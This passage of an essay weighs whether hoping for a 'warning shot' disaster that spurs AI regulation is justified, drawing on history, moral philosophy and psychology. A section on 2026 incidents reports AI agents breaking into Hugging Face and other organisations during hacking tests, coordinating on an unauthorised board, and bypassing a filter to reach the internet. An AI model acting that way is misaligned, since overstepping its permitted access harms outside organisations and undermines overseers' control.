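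Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting scheme for pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. Someone who makes or sees a mistake sends NASA a report. Analysts remove the names, look for patterns and alert the people who can fix the problem. NASA is a useful go-between because it cannot punish anyone. The aviation regulator, which can fine pilots and suspend their licences, does not receive the names. It also usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days.

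The scheme has collected more than 2 million reports. Nobody can say how many crashes it has prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades. Reporting is also voluntary, so the number of reports about a problem does not show how often it occurs. But the scheme deals with the weakness that Dillon and Tinsley identified. A pilot who lands safely after a mistake might otherwise count the flight as a success, but an analyst with fifty similar reports can see that the mistake is likely to cause an accident eventually.

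This sort of warning works without public alarm because airlines already consider crashes unacceptable. They also share an interest in avoiding them, since one crash frightens passengers away from every airline. Such a warning would be much less useful for persuading a government to restrict an unwilling industry, which is what the executive in Russell's story wanted a disaster to do.

### What a film about nuclear war changed

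Fiction can show people a disaster that has not happened. On 20 November 1983, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri and the slow collapse that follows. About 100 million people watched it. Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons hoped it would greatly increase their support, and advocates of nuclear deterrence feared it would.

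The film did not have the effect either side expected. For *Before and after the day after* (1986), Crossen, Smith and colleagues surveyed random samples of Americans by telephone just before and just after the broadcast, and examined calls and letters to the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and anti-nuclear groups. The film did not change views of nuclear weapons or set off a new movement. The one surprise was a rise in support for President Ronald Reagan, whose arms build-up many of the film's admirers opposed.

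Surveys taken on the night of a broadcast cannot detect slower changes, and these mostly asked about policy. For *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) questioned people about their feelings and plans two weeks before the film and again afterwards. After the film, people thought about nuclear war more and were more likely to say they intended to do something to prevent it. But they also had less faith that anything they did would help, and less desire to survive a nuclear war. Many of these changes appeared among people who had not watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak attribute this to the surrounding controversy, though comparing the same people before and after an event cannot rule out the influence of other news.

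Part of the explanation may be that the film's makers had little left to persuade people of. Overpeck (2012), in *‘Remember! It's Only a Movie!’*, recalls that polls in 1982 already found that as many as eight in ten Americans supported a freeze. About as many doubted that the Soviet Union would honour one, and a film set in Kansas could not change that. Powell (2023), in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, finds that Americans' sense that nuclear war was imminent had peaked in 1982 and was already falling when the film appeared.

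Powell draws on a study of American high-school students that separated concern from despair. Students who often worried about nuclear war were more interested in politics and more willing to take part. Students who thought annihilation was likely, and that humanity would probably not survive, were less interested. The study measured a correlation, so despair may not have caused the apathy. But the finding suggests that a frightening enough warning could discourage the people it reaches, especially if they see nothing useful to do.

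The astronomer Carl Sagan faced this difficulty the same autumn. In a magazine article for tens of millions of readers, he explained that smoke from burning cities could darken and freeze much of the planet. A box beside the article suggested that readers write one letter to Reagan and another to the Soviet leader. Powell notes that this action was small compared with the danger. Sagan's warning met Elmore's third condition only very weakly.

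The film's best-known supposed success was its effect on Reagan, who saw it about a month before the public did. Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, credits it with making the world safer for a time, and Lowry, in *How ‘The Day After’ brought Americans together*, thinks it "almost surely" hastened the end of the Cold War. Reagan wrote in his diary, quoted in Mental Floss' *When The Day After Terrorized 100 Million Viewers*, that the film had left him "greatly depressed". But he concluded that America must have a deterrent and must see that nuclear war never happened, which was already his policy.

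Overpeck finds that the film had no immediate effect on Reagan's foreign policy. Reagan still insisted on placing new missiles in Europe and sped up research on missile defence, and the United States and the Soviet Union did not resume arms talks for more than a year. Reagan did become more conciliatory later, but by then the Soviet military had come close to mistaking a NATO exercise for a real attack in early November 1983, and Mikhail Gorbachev had taken power in Moscow in 1985. The film may have been one influence among several. A warning that reached only the president could still matter a great deal, but the only evidence that this one did is a diary entry and Reagan's change of tone.

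### Honest demonstrations and faked accidents

A demonstration shows people that something dangerous is possible by doing it under controlled conditions, as some scientists wanted to do with the atomic bomb in 1945. In 2007, engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory attacked a large diesel generator through its electronic controls. They opened and closed circuit breakers at the wrong moments, which made the generator shake, smoke and break down. Until then, many people in the industry had thought of hacking as a threat to data, not to heavy machinery. The engineers filmed the proof, and nobody lost power. But many electricity companies were still slow to fix the weakness.

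After a demonstration, an audience can always find a reason why it does not count. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* proposes asking politicians or military officers beforehand whether they would agree that something had to be done if a particular demonstration succeeded. A firm commitment would be better. Either would have helped with the experiment on deceptive AI, where people began arguing about what the result meant only after the researchers had it. An official who had said in advance what would convince her would find it harder to dismiss the result, though that might make her unwilling to say.

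Simulations can come closer to real experience. *Playing with fire*, a study of house fires in virtual reality, starts from the idea that people underestimate a danger until they have lived through it. It also cites an earlier study in which people who had been through a flood felt more vulnerable than others. They were more willing to limit the damage inside their homes, for instance by tying up the curtains, but no more willing to put sandbags outside. Even after a real disaster, people may learn to cope with the next one instead of preventing it.

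Cappelen and colleagues raise the possibility that people who want a ban on powerful AI could fake an accident. A convincing fake might produce the same fear as a real accident without any victims. It differs from the Idaho demonstration because it works only while people believe it was real. The Idaho engineers told everyone that they had staged the attack, described how they did it and let other experts check whether it would work elsewhere, so their audience learned something true about generators. A faked accident gives people no information about the risk, because it would look the same whether or not the technology was dangerous.

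A false report can change policy. In August 1964, Lyndon Johnson's administration told Congress that North Vietnamese boats had attacked American destroyers twice in the Gulf of Tonkin. The second attack almost certainly never took place, and officials kept quiet about their doubts. Congress authorised the use of force three days after the supposed attack. When the doubts came out, they badly damaged public trust in the government's account of the Vietnam War. If campaigners faked an AI accident and were exposed, companies could answer every later warning by pointing to the fake.

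The line between the two is not always sharp. If researchers set up a test so that an AI system can hardly avoid misbehaving, and then announce the result without describing the setup, they have done an experiment but not given an honest demonstration.

### The AI incidents of 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a test of how well they could hack. The break-in was real and had not been planned as a demonstration. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

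METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a *Brief independent investigation* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test would score them.

Other incidents soon became public. On 30 July, Anthropic said that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). It disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got round a filter meant to keep it off the internet and questioned an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI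 pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

These incidents had an unusually clear cause, since the companies said that their AI systems were responsible. The other features that Cappelen and colleagues list were weaker. Nobody died, and most people noticed no disruption. Describing the cause as "badly configured tests" also invites the response that the philosophers predict, which is to blame human error and fix the configuration. Anyone inclined to see a resilient near miss could say that the companies found and stopped the problem.

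The companies nevertheless changed their practices. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. After the September incident, OpenAI stopped most work in which its most capable models use tools. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), linked that pause instead to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. On either account, misconduct by AI systems that killed no one led to the pause.

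The incidents caused only some of the caution. In early August, OpenAI had said that it could not rule out critically dangerous hacking abilities in its next model, GPT-6 Astra, and had paused the parts of its work on the model that lacked stronger controls. That test result would have been a reason for caution even if Hugging Face had never been attacked. The August pauses were also short. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August. It began releasing Astra on 3 September, less than eight weeks after the break-in.

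The incidents are harder to credit with changes in the law. New York's RAISE Act, which regulates developers of the most powerful models from January 2027, was already in its final form by April, as Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) shows. The American consumer protection agency's investigation of AI companies became public in September, but Axios, in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026), reports that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. In Europe, the attack did not stop a law that postponed the rules for high-risk AI until late 2027 and 2028. Lawmakers had been working on the delay since the previous year, and the law came into force on 27 July, two weeks after the attack.

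The voluntary accord of 29 September is less clear-cut. President Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord's main limitation, reflected in the title of the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), is that nobody can enforce it in court. A summer of incidents probably made the accord easier to arrange, but it also followed a public appeal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to slow AI development. His reasons included evidence that AI systems were starting to speed up AI research.

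Cappelen and colleagues quote Amodei explaining in 2024 why governments could not yet make the AI industry do what they wanted: "Right now, we don't have an emergency." By September 2026, he was asking for restraint, though no AI disaster had killed thousands of people in between.

The essay *Warning shots* draws an optimistic lesson from such developments. It argues that people care about the danger but have not been paying attention, so less harmful events such as the Hugging Face break-in, along with public statements by experts, could be enough of a warning. It also says that concern about AI has grown very fast since the start of 2026. This account fits the companies' behaviour better than the legislators', at least up to early October.

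Some advocates of a halt to more powerful AI were much more pessimistic that year. For several possible disasters, they asked whether people would notice, whether they would blame AI, and whether they would then want less of it. They thought people would not blame AI for a pandemic, because scientists might never establish that AI had helped to make the virus, and that cyberattacks would probably lead people to buy more AI for defence. In July 2026, hackers disrupted water utilities in Minnesota, and it was not clear whether they had used AI. The advocates concluded that quite possibly no warning would produce an adequate response.

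The two sides disagree partly because they want different things from a warning. If an adequate response means safer tests, outside auditors and a few weeks' pause, the incidents of 2026 achieved some of it without any deaths. If it means a worldwide halt lasting decades, neither those incidents nor Chernobyl came close to achieving it.

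## Is it wrong to hope for a warning disaster?

Hoping for a warning disaster makes sense only if the disaster would do some good, and the evidence so far gives plenty of reason to doubt that it would. But suppose that a three-week blackout would kill 30,000 people, that governments would respond with laws that cut the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, and that nothing less harmful would persuade them to act.

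Imagine a woman who knows all this and cares equally about everyone alive. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million people on average, so if she hoped that the power would stay on, she would be hoping for a far worse outcome for the people she cares about. The blackout's 30,000 deaths may horrify her, but so should the much larger number that the laws would prevent. If she refused to want the blackout only because the wish felt ugly, she would be putting her own comfort ahead of other people's lives.

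Taurek would reject this argument, since he denied that more deaths are worse. But anyone who thinks more deaths are worse has a strong reason to prefer the blackout.

### Does preferring it mean hoping for it?

A person can rank two bad outcomes without hoping for either. If a surgeon tells a patient that he may lose a toe or his whole foot to an infection, the patient would rather lose the toe, but he hopes to keep both.

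Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher who rejects moral constraints, debated a similar point with a reader of his essay *The Cost of Constraints* (2021). The reader judged that one murder that prevented five others would be a less bad outcome than the five murders. Chappell replied that anyone who really prefers an outcome will hope beforehand that it happens. The reader answered that he would prefer the single murder if he had to rank the two outcomes, but did not hope for it, because he hoped that nobody would die.

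The reader's answer works as long as there is something better to hope for. Once the surgeon says the patient must lose either the toe or the foot, the patient will start hoping it is the toe. The executive in Russell's story was pessimistic about politics and saw only two possibilities, so he was much closer to hoping for a Chernobyl than someone who thinks governments might regulate AI without one.

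Someone who sees only two possibilities can still accept that the blackout would be the better one without hoping for it. Hoping usually involves thinking about a possibility repeatedly, looking for signs of it and feeling disappointed when it becomes less likely. Nobody is obliged to do this just because one outcome is better, especially if it would make them worse at preventing disasters.

### Elmore's objection

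Holly Elmore has often heard people on her side of the AI debate say that they just have to hope for warning shots. She finds this callous. "I will never hope for a disaster", she writes, because disasters are what she is trying to prevent. She adds that thinking about the silver lining of a failed mission distracts campaigners.

But people can work to prevent something and still, in a particular case, hope for a mild instance of it. A cardiologist tries to prevent heart attacks, but if a patient ignores all her advice, she may hope he has a small one that frightens him into taking his pills before he has a fatal one. Few people would call her callous. Hoping for a blackout is harder to defend because the people who die in it get nothing from the laws that follow, whereas the patient who suffers the small heart attack also benefits from it.

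A commenter on Elmore's essay suggested avoiding the moral discomfort by hoping for "windows of opportunity" instead of warning shots. A window of opportunity is any moment when politicians and the public pay unusual attention, whatever the reason.

Whether hoping for a window of opportunity differs from hoping for a disaster depends on what the person thinks could open the window. Suppose a man hopes that his finances will improve. If he might win a promotion or might inherit money from a rich aunt, that is a fair description of his hope. If the inheritance is his only prospect, he is hoping for his aunt to die. An election, a convincing demonstration or a near miss could make politicians pay attention to AI, and a person who would welcome any of these is not hoping for deaths in particular. But the executive believed that only a disaster like Chernobyl would move governments, so even if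 he said that he was hoping for a window of opportunity, he would still be hoping for a disaster.

One way to tell whether someone is hoping for a warning disaster is to ask how she would feel if engineers foiled an attack on the power grid. If she would be even a little disappointed, she was hoping for the disaster. Asking whether she would take the political opportunity without the deaths doesn't help, because almost anyone would.

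Elmore agreed with the commenter's practical suggestions, such as keeping policy proposals ready for when people will listen. None of these suggestions requires hoping for a disaster.

### Wanting deaths for what they lead to

The philosopher Thomas Hurka's theory of virtue helps to separate callousness from worse faults. In *Right Act, Virtuous Motive*, Hurka (2010) defines virtue as having the appropriate attitude to good and evil things. It is virtuous to love a good for its own sake and to hate an evil for its own sake. It is vicious to love an evil for its own sake, as a malicious person does when he enjoys someone else's pain.

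A person who hopes for a blackout for the laws it would bring need not be malicious in this sense. She can hate the deaths for themselves and want them only for what they lead to, as someone who wants a painful operation can hate the pain. In *Vices as Higher-level Evils* (2001), Hurka separates malice from vices of indifference, such as callousness. Elmore therefore chose the right word, because the danger for someone who hopes for a warning disaster is that the deaths will hardly trouble her.

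Hurka thinks attitudes should also be proportional to how good or bad their objects are. If one person's pain is five times worse than another's, it should ideally distress an onlooker five times as much. Caring four times as much is only a slight shortfall, but a large disproportion is a vice. If a disaster would kill 30,000 people but save 50,000 on average, a perfectly virtuous person would want to avoid the 30,000 deaths three-fifths as strongly as the 50,000. She might hope for the disaster on balance, but she would also dread it and would not sound cheerful about it.

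When extinction is at stake, the same rule makes it harder to condemn the hope. A one-percentage-point cut in the risk prevents, on average, more than 2,600 times as many deaths as the blackout causes, so the concern of somebody who thought only about the blackout would be out of proportion. The rule still requires that the deaths of 30,000 strangers distress a person 30,000 times as much as the death of one, which is more than anyone can feel.

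Hurka also thinks that people who care about good and evil will make sure they know the relevant facts. He describes a prosecutor who prosecutes an innocent man because she did not do the simple work that would have cleared him. Her ignorance shows that she did not care enough. Similarly, someone who hopes for a blackout without ever asking whether blackouts lead to good laws is willing, on a hunch, to see thousands of people die.

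Some people who hope for a warning want vindication as well as the laws. Elmore describes the fantasy as one in which the public finally realises that the campaigners were right. A review of Saul Smilansky's *Ten Moral Paradoxes* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a related kind of bad faith in some moral crusaders. They value the crusade, so the evil they are fighting is useful to them, though they cannot admit it. Someone who wants a disaster partly to prove her critics wrong would be weighing thousands of deaths against her own reputation, which on Hurka's view is a gross form of selfishness.

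### What the victims could say

Even if the person hoping for the blackout is neither malicious nor callous, someone who will die in it could still complain, "You want me dead because my death will be useful."

The doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, helps explain the force of this complaint. People who accept the doctrine think that harming people intentionally, as an end or as a means, is harder to justify than causing the same harm as a side effect. The usual example compares two bomber pilots. One destroys a weapons factory, knowing that the explosion will kill 100 people who live next to it. The other bombs 100 people in their homes to terrify their government into surrendering. Both kill the same number of people, but many people think the second pilot does something worse because he uses his victims' deaths to achieve his goal.

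A similar distinction applies to wishes. A man who hopes his city will build a metro may know that a few construction workers will probably die, but he would still have everything he hoped for if they all survived. Hoping for a warning disaster is more like bombing the homes, because the deaths are supposed to frighten the government. If nobody died in the blackout, a person who had hoped for a warning might be glad for the patients but worry that parliament would now do nothing.

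She could reply that she wants the shock and not the deaths. But the pilot could also say that he only needs the enemy government to believe that people have died, and few would accept that as an excuse. Her reply is more convincing if disruption alone could shock the government. After the Colonial Pipeline attack, queues for petrol were enough to bring binding rules. If a blackout and closed banks would have the same effect, the deaths of hospital patients would be a side effect of what she hopes for. So it is easier to defend hoping for a frightening blackout than for a large death toll.

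She could also point out that the doctrine is about conduct, and that unlike the pilot, who uses people, she has done nothing to anybody. This is true, and it makes her wish much less serious than his act. But the victims' complaint is partly that she regards them as a way to change the law.

### When somebody causes the disaster

Hinton's example was a blackout caused by a cyberattack, so somebody would be responsible for the deaths. This raises the question of whether a bystander may hope that someone else will do wrong.

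Dougherty (2013) gives a simple example of such a wrong, in which the mafia will kill two strangers unless you kill a third. Deontologists, who believe in moral constraints, generally think you must not kill the third person. Should an onlooker still hope that you will?

The philosopher Kieran Setiya holds that if you should not harm one person in a way that would benefit others, you should generally not want anyone else to do it either. He applies this principle to an innocent stranger whose death would save five people from being killed. If the five can be saved only by killing the stranger, Setiya says, "the damage has been done", and killing him makes things worse. Chappell discusses Setiya's paper *Must Consequentialists Kill?* in *Iterating Badness in the Paradox of Deontology* (2017).

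Setiya closely links what people should prefer to what they should do. According to *Drawing the Consequentialism / Deontology Distinction* (2017), another of Chappell's essays, Setiya defines consequentialism as the view that people should choose an act whose consequences they should prefer, and that everyone should prefer the same consequences. Setiya thinks someone can accept both claims and still refuse to kill one person to save five, because everyone should prefer that the killing not take place. In *Setiya on consequentialism and constraints* (2021), Cox and Hammerton reply that his account misses some features of moral constraints. If Setiya is right, people should not hope for a cyberattack that it would be wrong to launch, even if it would lead to excellent laws.

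In *Preference and Prevention*, Chappell (2022) argues that nobody can hold this view and also take killing seriously enough. In Chappell's example, five murderers are each about to kill someone, and Paul can stop them only by killing an innocent person. If each ordinary murder counts as one unit of badness, six murders are one unit worse than five.

If Paul kills for the sake of the five and his plan fails, six people die. That cannot be worse than if he had killed for fun while the five other murders went ahead. The failed rescue is therefore at most one unit worse than the five murders. But Setiya has to say that a successful rescue is also worse than the five murders. Success is then less than one unit better than failure, although it saves five lives. Chappell thinks any decent view has to treat those five lives as mattering more than that.

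A commenter on Chappell's 2017 essay, apparently Setiya, says that such conclusions sound odd only because people assume that an outcome's badness depends on the badness of its parts. This reply may answer Chappell's earlier criticisms, but his newer argument compares whole outcomes. It requires only that, once Paul has killed, five further murders make things much worse than one further murder normally would.

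Deontologists can escape the argument by saying that constraints apply only to the person who is deciding what to do. Paul must not kill, but a bystander may hope that he does. In *Deontologists Shouldn't Vote*, Chappell reports that nearly every deontologist who has commented on his paper has ended up taking this position, which he calls "quiet" deontology. In *No-one can reasonably want others to successfully follow it*, he calls it absurd to believe in constraints and silently cheer on the people who break them. He also asks what the point would be of a morality that everyone should want other people to disobey.

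Neither position rules out every hope for a warning disaster. A quiet deontologist could hope for the cyberattack while believing that nobody should launch it. Setiya's principle is about people who cause harm, so it applies less clearly to a blackout caused by an unforeseeable software failure. One of Chappell's readers notes that Setiya treats accidental deaths that save others differently from killings. So a person might reasonably prefer the accident but not the attack, even if both killed the same number of people and led to the same laws. Many AI disasters would be hard to classify as either accidents or attacks. In the Hugging Face break-in, nobody at OpenAI had planned the attack, but people had set up the test from which the agents escaped.

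Chappell's argument is less controversial when applied to a disaster that has already happened. Once a disaster has killed 30,000 people, everyone has a strong reason to hope that it leads to good laws, whether or not they thought it right to hope for the disaster. A man can hope that his brother's funeral will reconcile the family without having hoped for his brother to die. Elmore herself wants people to prepare so that the public will understand a disaster if one happens.

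### Can a private hope be wrong?

All these objections assume that a wish can be morally wrong even if nobody acts on it. George Sher denies this in *A wild west of the mind* (2021), where he argues that no thought is morally forbidden, however nasty, as long as the person does not act on it. On his view, a woman who privately hopes for a blackout wrongs nobody, even if her motive is pure malice.

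Sher accepts, as his critic Director notes, that a person's thoughts can reflect badly on her character. He could therefore agree with Elmore that hoping for a disaster is callous and still deny that anyone has a duty not to hope for one. This would be a natural way to settle much of the dispute, since Elmore condemns the attitude without claiming that it violates anyone's rights.

Director argues that Sher's reasoning would excuse too much. If a thought cannot be wrong because nobody else ever encounters it, then words spoken where nobody can hear them cannot be wrong either. Director also argues that thoughts can harm people who never feel the harm. On that view, a patient who dies in the blackout might have a complaint against a stranger who wished for the blackout, even if the patient never learned of the wish.

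Swenson (2023), in *Risky Thoughts*, considers a different objection, that some thoughts are wrong because they make harm outside the mind too likely. This objection is weak against a retired teacher who hopes for a blackout, but much stronger against the head of an AI company who hopes for the same thing.

Sher's argument covers only private thoughts, but the executive told Russell his view. Telling someone is an act, and people can judge it by its effects. It might help by showing how frightened people in the industry are, or do harm by making a disaster seem acceptable.

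### Each person's chances

A utilitarian can answer the victims' complaint by pointing to the larger number of people who live. That will not satisfy a contractualist, who thinks principles must be justifiable to each person affected, not just to the group. But ex-ante contractualism, which assesses a risk by what each person could expect from it beforehand, offers a better answer.

If the 30,000 victims could be anyone among the world's eight billion people, each person has a 1 in 267,000 chance of dying in the blackout, about the average person's risk of dying in a road crash over nine days. But the blackout also lowers everyone's chance of dying in an extinction by 1 in 100, which is more than 2,600 times as much. Anyone who cared only about her own survival would have good reason to want the blackout. The person who hopes for it could therefore tell each victim that, as far as anyone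 knew, it improved the victim's own chances of survival.

This is better than telling him that his death was useful to others, but it depends on the risks being spread evenly. When both disasters strike at random among the same people, each person's chance of survival improves exactly when expected deaths fall, so the argument leads to the same answer as the break-even formula.

The two answers can differ when people know beforehand who is likely to die. Russell expected an attack on the power grid to kill people who rely on hospitals and deliveries of medicine. Suppose that all 30,000 victims will come from a group of 300,000 patients who depend on electrical equipment. Each patient has a 1 in 10 chance of dying in the blackout, but gets only a 1 in 100 reduction in the risk of dying in an extinction. On average, the blackout still saves far more people than it kills, but it is no longer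 in the patients' own interest to accept it.

In general, if all the victims will come from an identifiable group of fewer than 3 million people, the members of that group can expect to lose more than they gain. Taurek's argument for the coast guard captain has the same weakness.

Age matters too. If extinction would come in 20 years, a 95-year-old woman gains practically nothing from a lower risk of it, but a blackout next winter could easily kill her. She may still want the blackout for the sake of her great-grandchildren, but that would be generous of her, and other people have no right to assume she will be generous.

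It is also unclear how much weight to give to ignorance about who would be harmed. Perhaps a flaw in one country's power grid has already determined which hospitals would lose power. The 1 in 267,000 figure then reflects only that people do not know where the flaw is. Someone who could find out which patients are at risk, but chose not to, could hardly defend her hope by saying that everybody faced the same odds.

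*Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* (John 2014) examines a related conflict in public health, between saving the greatest number of people and saving those most at risk. John finds that ex-ante contractualism matches common intuitions in many such cases, however one interprets the probabilities. But he thinks it may be impossible to make the theory fit all of them, and that it cannot provide a complete ethics of risk. The blackout illustrates the difficulty, because most people would feel differently about hoping for it if they had a list of the likely victims, even if the list made no difference to how many would die.

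### Being glad afterwards

Once the blackout has happened, nobody can prevent the deaths it caused, and the question is whether it is wrong to be glad it happened. Smilansky (2005) argues in *On Not Being Sorry About The Morally Bad* that it is sometimes permissible not to be sorry when something bad happens, and perhaps even to be happy about it.

Smilansky thinks that a person may be glad of an event that it would have been wrong to cause or allow. In an example that Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adapts from his later book, a bus full of racist thugs is heading towards a cliff, and you are one of the people they despise. It would be wrong to help the bus over the edge, or to let it go over if you could safely stop it by lowering a barrier. But if it goes over before you can do anything, you may be glad that it did.

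Smilansky thinks there are limits to what people may be glad about. He thinks it is wrong to be glad that a ship full of elderly Buddhists sank and everyone drowned, or that the Holocaust happened, even for someone who would never have been born without it.

The victims of a blackout would be much more like the passengers on the ship than the thugs on the bus, because they would have done nothing to make their deaths seem fitting. But the sinking of the ship did no good, and the Holocaust was an immense evil even though some people owe their existence to it. A blackout that prevented a far larger catastrophe would do more good than harm, which is a better reason for gladness than any of these examples provides. Smilansky's argument therefore does not settle whether it would be wrong to be glad of the blackout. It does show that someone can consistently believe that nobody should cause or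 allow such a disaster and still be glad of it later.

The MERS outbreak in South Korea killed 38 people, and the reforms that followed may have saved more than 1,200 from Covid. A Korean doctor could reasonably conclude that the outbreak left the country better off. But if the doctor told a woman whose mother was among the 38 that he was glad it had happened, it would be worse than rude, because the people saved from Covid were different people and their survival did not make up for her mother's death.

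This is why regret can remain even when someone thinks everything turned out for the best. Hurka thinks a malicious pleasure is good as a pleasure and evil as malice, though the evil usually outweighs the good. In the same way, a death that leads to good laws is still an evil, and sorrow is still the right response to it. The doctor can be glad that the reforms worked and still wish her country had made them without anyone dying.

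People who helped to cause a disaster may feel another kind of regret. Sussman (2014), in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, discusses an example from the English philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child who has darted into the road. The driver did nothing wrong, but Williams expected him to feel agent-regret, which is close to self-reproach. A woman who only hoped for a blackout did not cause it, so she has no reason to feel agent-regret about the deaths, though she might be ashamed of having wanted them. The executive might have reason to feel it if his own company's system caused the blackout. He would be at best in the driver's position, and he would have to ask himself whether thinking that a disaster was the best case had made him less careful.

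## How do people judge such a hope, and what does it do to those who hold it?

Psychologists do not seem to have studied how people judge someone who hopes for a warning disaster. They have studied a similar case, in which someone bets on a disaster and so has a reason to want it.

### Betting on an earthquake

*Benefiting From Misfortune* (Inbar, Pizarro and Cushman, 2012) describes four experiments with American adults. In the first, 97 people read about Mr Green, a fund manager who buys catastrophe bonds. In one version, the bonds pay off only if a severe earthquake strikes a poor country within two years, and it does. In the other, they pay off only if no earthquake strikes, and none does. Participants rated how wrong and blameworthy his purchase was on a scale from 1 to 9. The average was 4.3 when he profited from the earthquake and 2.4 when he profited from its absence, although buying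 a bond cannot cause an earthquake.

The second experiment tested whether reading about an earthquake had upset people and made them look for someone to blame. This time, 200 participants read about an investor who bet that a company's shares would rise or fall. They blamed the investor more for betting on a fall, and whether the shares then fell made no detectable difference.

The third experiment, with 116 people, is the most relevant to hoping. This time the bonds paid off if a hurricane struck. In one version, the bonds were a simple bet, and Green's firm made money only if the hurricane came. In another, they were a hedge. A hurricane would have ruined the firm's other investments, and the bonds made up the loss, so the firm did equally well either way. Participants also rated, from 1 to 9, how much Green wanted the hurricane. The average was 7.4 for the bet and 2.7 for the hedge. Blame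 was 4.8 for the bet and 2.3 for the hedge, which was no higher than for a manager who bet against the hurricane. How much participants thought Green wanted the hurricane statistically accounted for the difference in blame.

In the last experiment, Green bought disaster bonds and sold them the next day because his firm needed cash. The 145 participants blamed him more for buying the bonds than for selling them, though the same man did both. Inbar and colleagues conclude that people condemn an act that gives someone a reason to root for harm, rather than simply condemning everything a bad person does.

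The blame was mild, since even the highest average was just below the middle of the scale. Green also wanted to make money, whereas someone who hopes for a warning disaster wants fewer people to die. That better motive might excuse the hope if participants objected to profiting from a hurricane, but it might not if they objected to any desire for one. The experiments cannot separate these possibilities, because everyone in them who bet on harm did so for profit.

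People are also reluctant to make such bets themselves. In a study reported in *Explaining Reluctance to Benefit from Others' Misfortune* (Lelieveld, Inbar and Van Dijk, 2018), 104 students could bet up to three dollars on whether another person would draw a winning marble from a bowl. When the odds slightly favoured a win, 79 per cent bet on a win. When the odds slightly favoured a loss, only 31 per cent bet on a loss, and 57 per cent still bet on a win.

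In a later experiment, students who could profit from a stranger's loss were no more likely than others to say they wanted to avoid a nasty desire. They were more inclined to feel that their guess could affect the draw, though their average agreement was only about 3 on a scale from 1 to 7. In another experiment, 75 per cent avoided betting on the stranger's loss before the draw, but only 55 per cent did so once it had taken place. They were about as reluctant in private as in public.

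Those who judged Mr Green showed no sign of this superstition. People may therefore condemn the hope in others because of the desire behind it. They may recoil from their own hope partly because wishing for a blackout feels a little like causing one, but that feeling is not evidence that the hope is wrong.

### Trusting people who would sacrifice one to save five

Another group of experiments concerns trust. Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, used a dilemma in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless a man called Adam pushes a large stranger off a footbridge into its path. Participants learned what another person thought Adam should do, then played a game with that person. They could send the person part of a small sum of money. The experimenters would multiply the amount sent, and the person would decide how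 much to return.

In a game played for real money, 144 people sent 59 per cent of their money to a partner who thought it wrong to push the stranger and 40 per cent to a partner who approved. Given a choice, 74 per cent preferred the partner who would not push. Participants who approved of pushing showed no clear preference for partners who agreed with them.

The distrust depended on how the one person would die. It was weaker but persisted when Adam could drop the stranger through a trapdoor without touching him, and it mostly disappeared when Adam could save the five by switching the trolley to a track where it would kill one other worker. In an experiment with 740 people, 64 per cent of those who read the switch version preferred the partner who would sacrifice the one. Everett and colleagues think people distrust a willingness to use somebody as a means, and in the switch version the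 worker's death is only a side effect.

If that explanation is right, people should also be warier of a hope for a large death toll than of a hope for a frightening blackout. Saying that the judgement was painful may help only a little. In an experiment with 292 people, participants thought partners who approved of pushing the stranger were less immoral if those partners called the decision very difficult, but did not send them detectably more money.

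The main finding has been replicated at least once, by Bostyn and Roets in 2017, according to FORRT's *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, an entry in a database of replications. How widely the finding applies is less certain. In *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023) point out that earlier researchers had used only a few dilemmas and had not checked whether details such as a non-fatal injury would change the result.

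The distrust may also be mistaken. In a trust game with real money, people sent about 69 per cent of their money to partners who rejected the trapdoor sacrifice and 58 per cent to partners who accepted it (Capraro, Sippel and colleagues, 2019, *Correction*). Yet the partners who rejected the sacrifice were no more trustworthy than those who accepted it.

All these participants judged someone who approved of a killing. They might well have placed more trust in a woman who hopes for an accident, because she doesn't approve of anyone's act.

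### The Policy Analysis Market

In the summer of 2003, a US government project drew a much fiercer reaction than Mr Green did. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental research for the military, was paying for a Policy Analysis Market. Traders would bet on military activity, political instability and economic growth in eight Middle Eastern countries, and on totals such as the number of Westerners killed by terrorists. The price of a bet would combine what many people knew into a forecast.

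On 28 July, two senators attacked the plan. *A Case for Terror Futures?* (2003) reports that one of them, Ron Wyden, called it "a federal betting parlor on atrocities and terrorism". The next morning, the secretary of defense announced that the plan was over. Public trading was not due to start until January.

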